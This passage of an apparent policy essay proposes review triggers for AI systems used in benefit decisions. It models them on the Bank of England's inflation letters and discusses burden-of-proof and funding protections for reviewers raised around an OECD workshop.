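A threshold can also be used to trigger an explanation rather than to mark a forbidden level. In Britain, when inflation is more than one percentage point away from its target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and setting out what the bank will do. The national statistics office calculates the inflation rate, so the bank does not measure its own performance.

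A similar rule for AI might require a public review when the share of an AI system's benefit decisions that people overturn on appeal suddenly falls. The fall could mean that the system has improved, or that nobody is checking it any more. Reviewers could find out which, whereas anyone setting a threshold would have to assume the answer in advance. A badly chosen trigger would mostly waste some work, so governments could start with rough numbers and adjust them.

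Participants at the OECD workshop left open what should happen after someone crosses a threshold, which reviews also need to settle. Sahoo would require the organisations that deploy the AI to prove that it is acceptable, rather than leaving the public to prove harm. He also proposes constitutionally protected budgets for institutions that work on long-term prevention, so that new crises don't divert their money and staff. Reviewers would need the same protection and the power to suspend a system. Otherwise, companies could treat the review as a formality.
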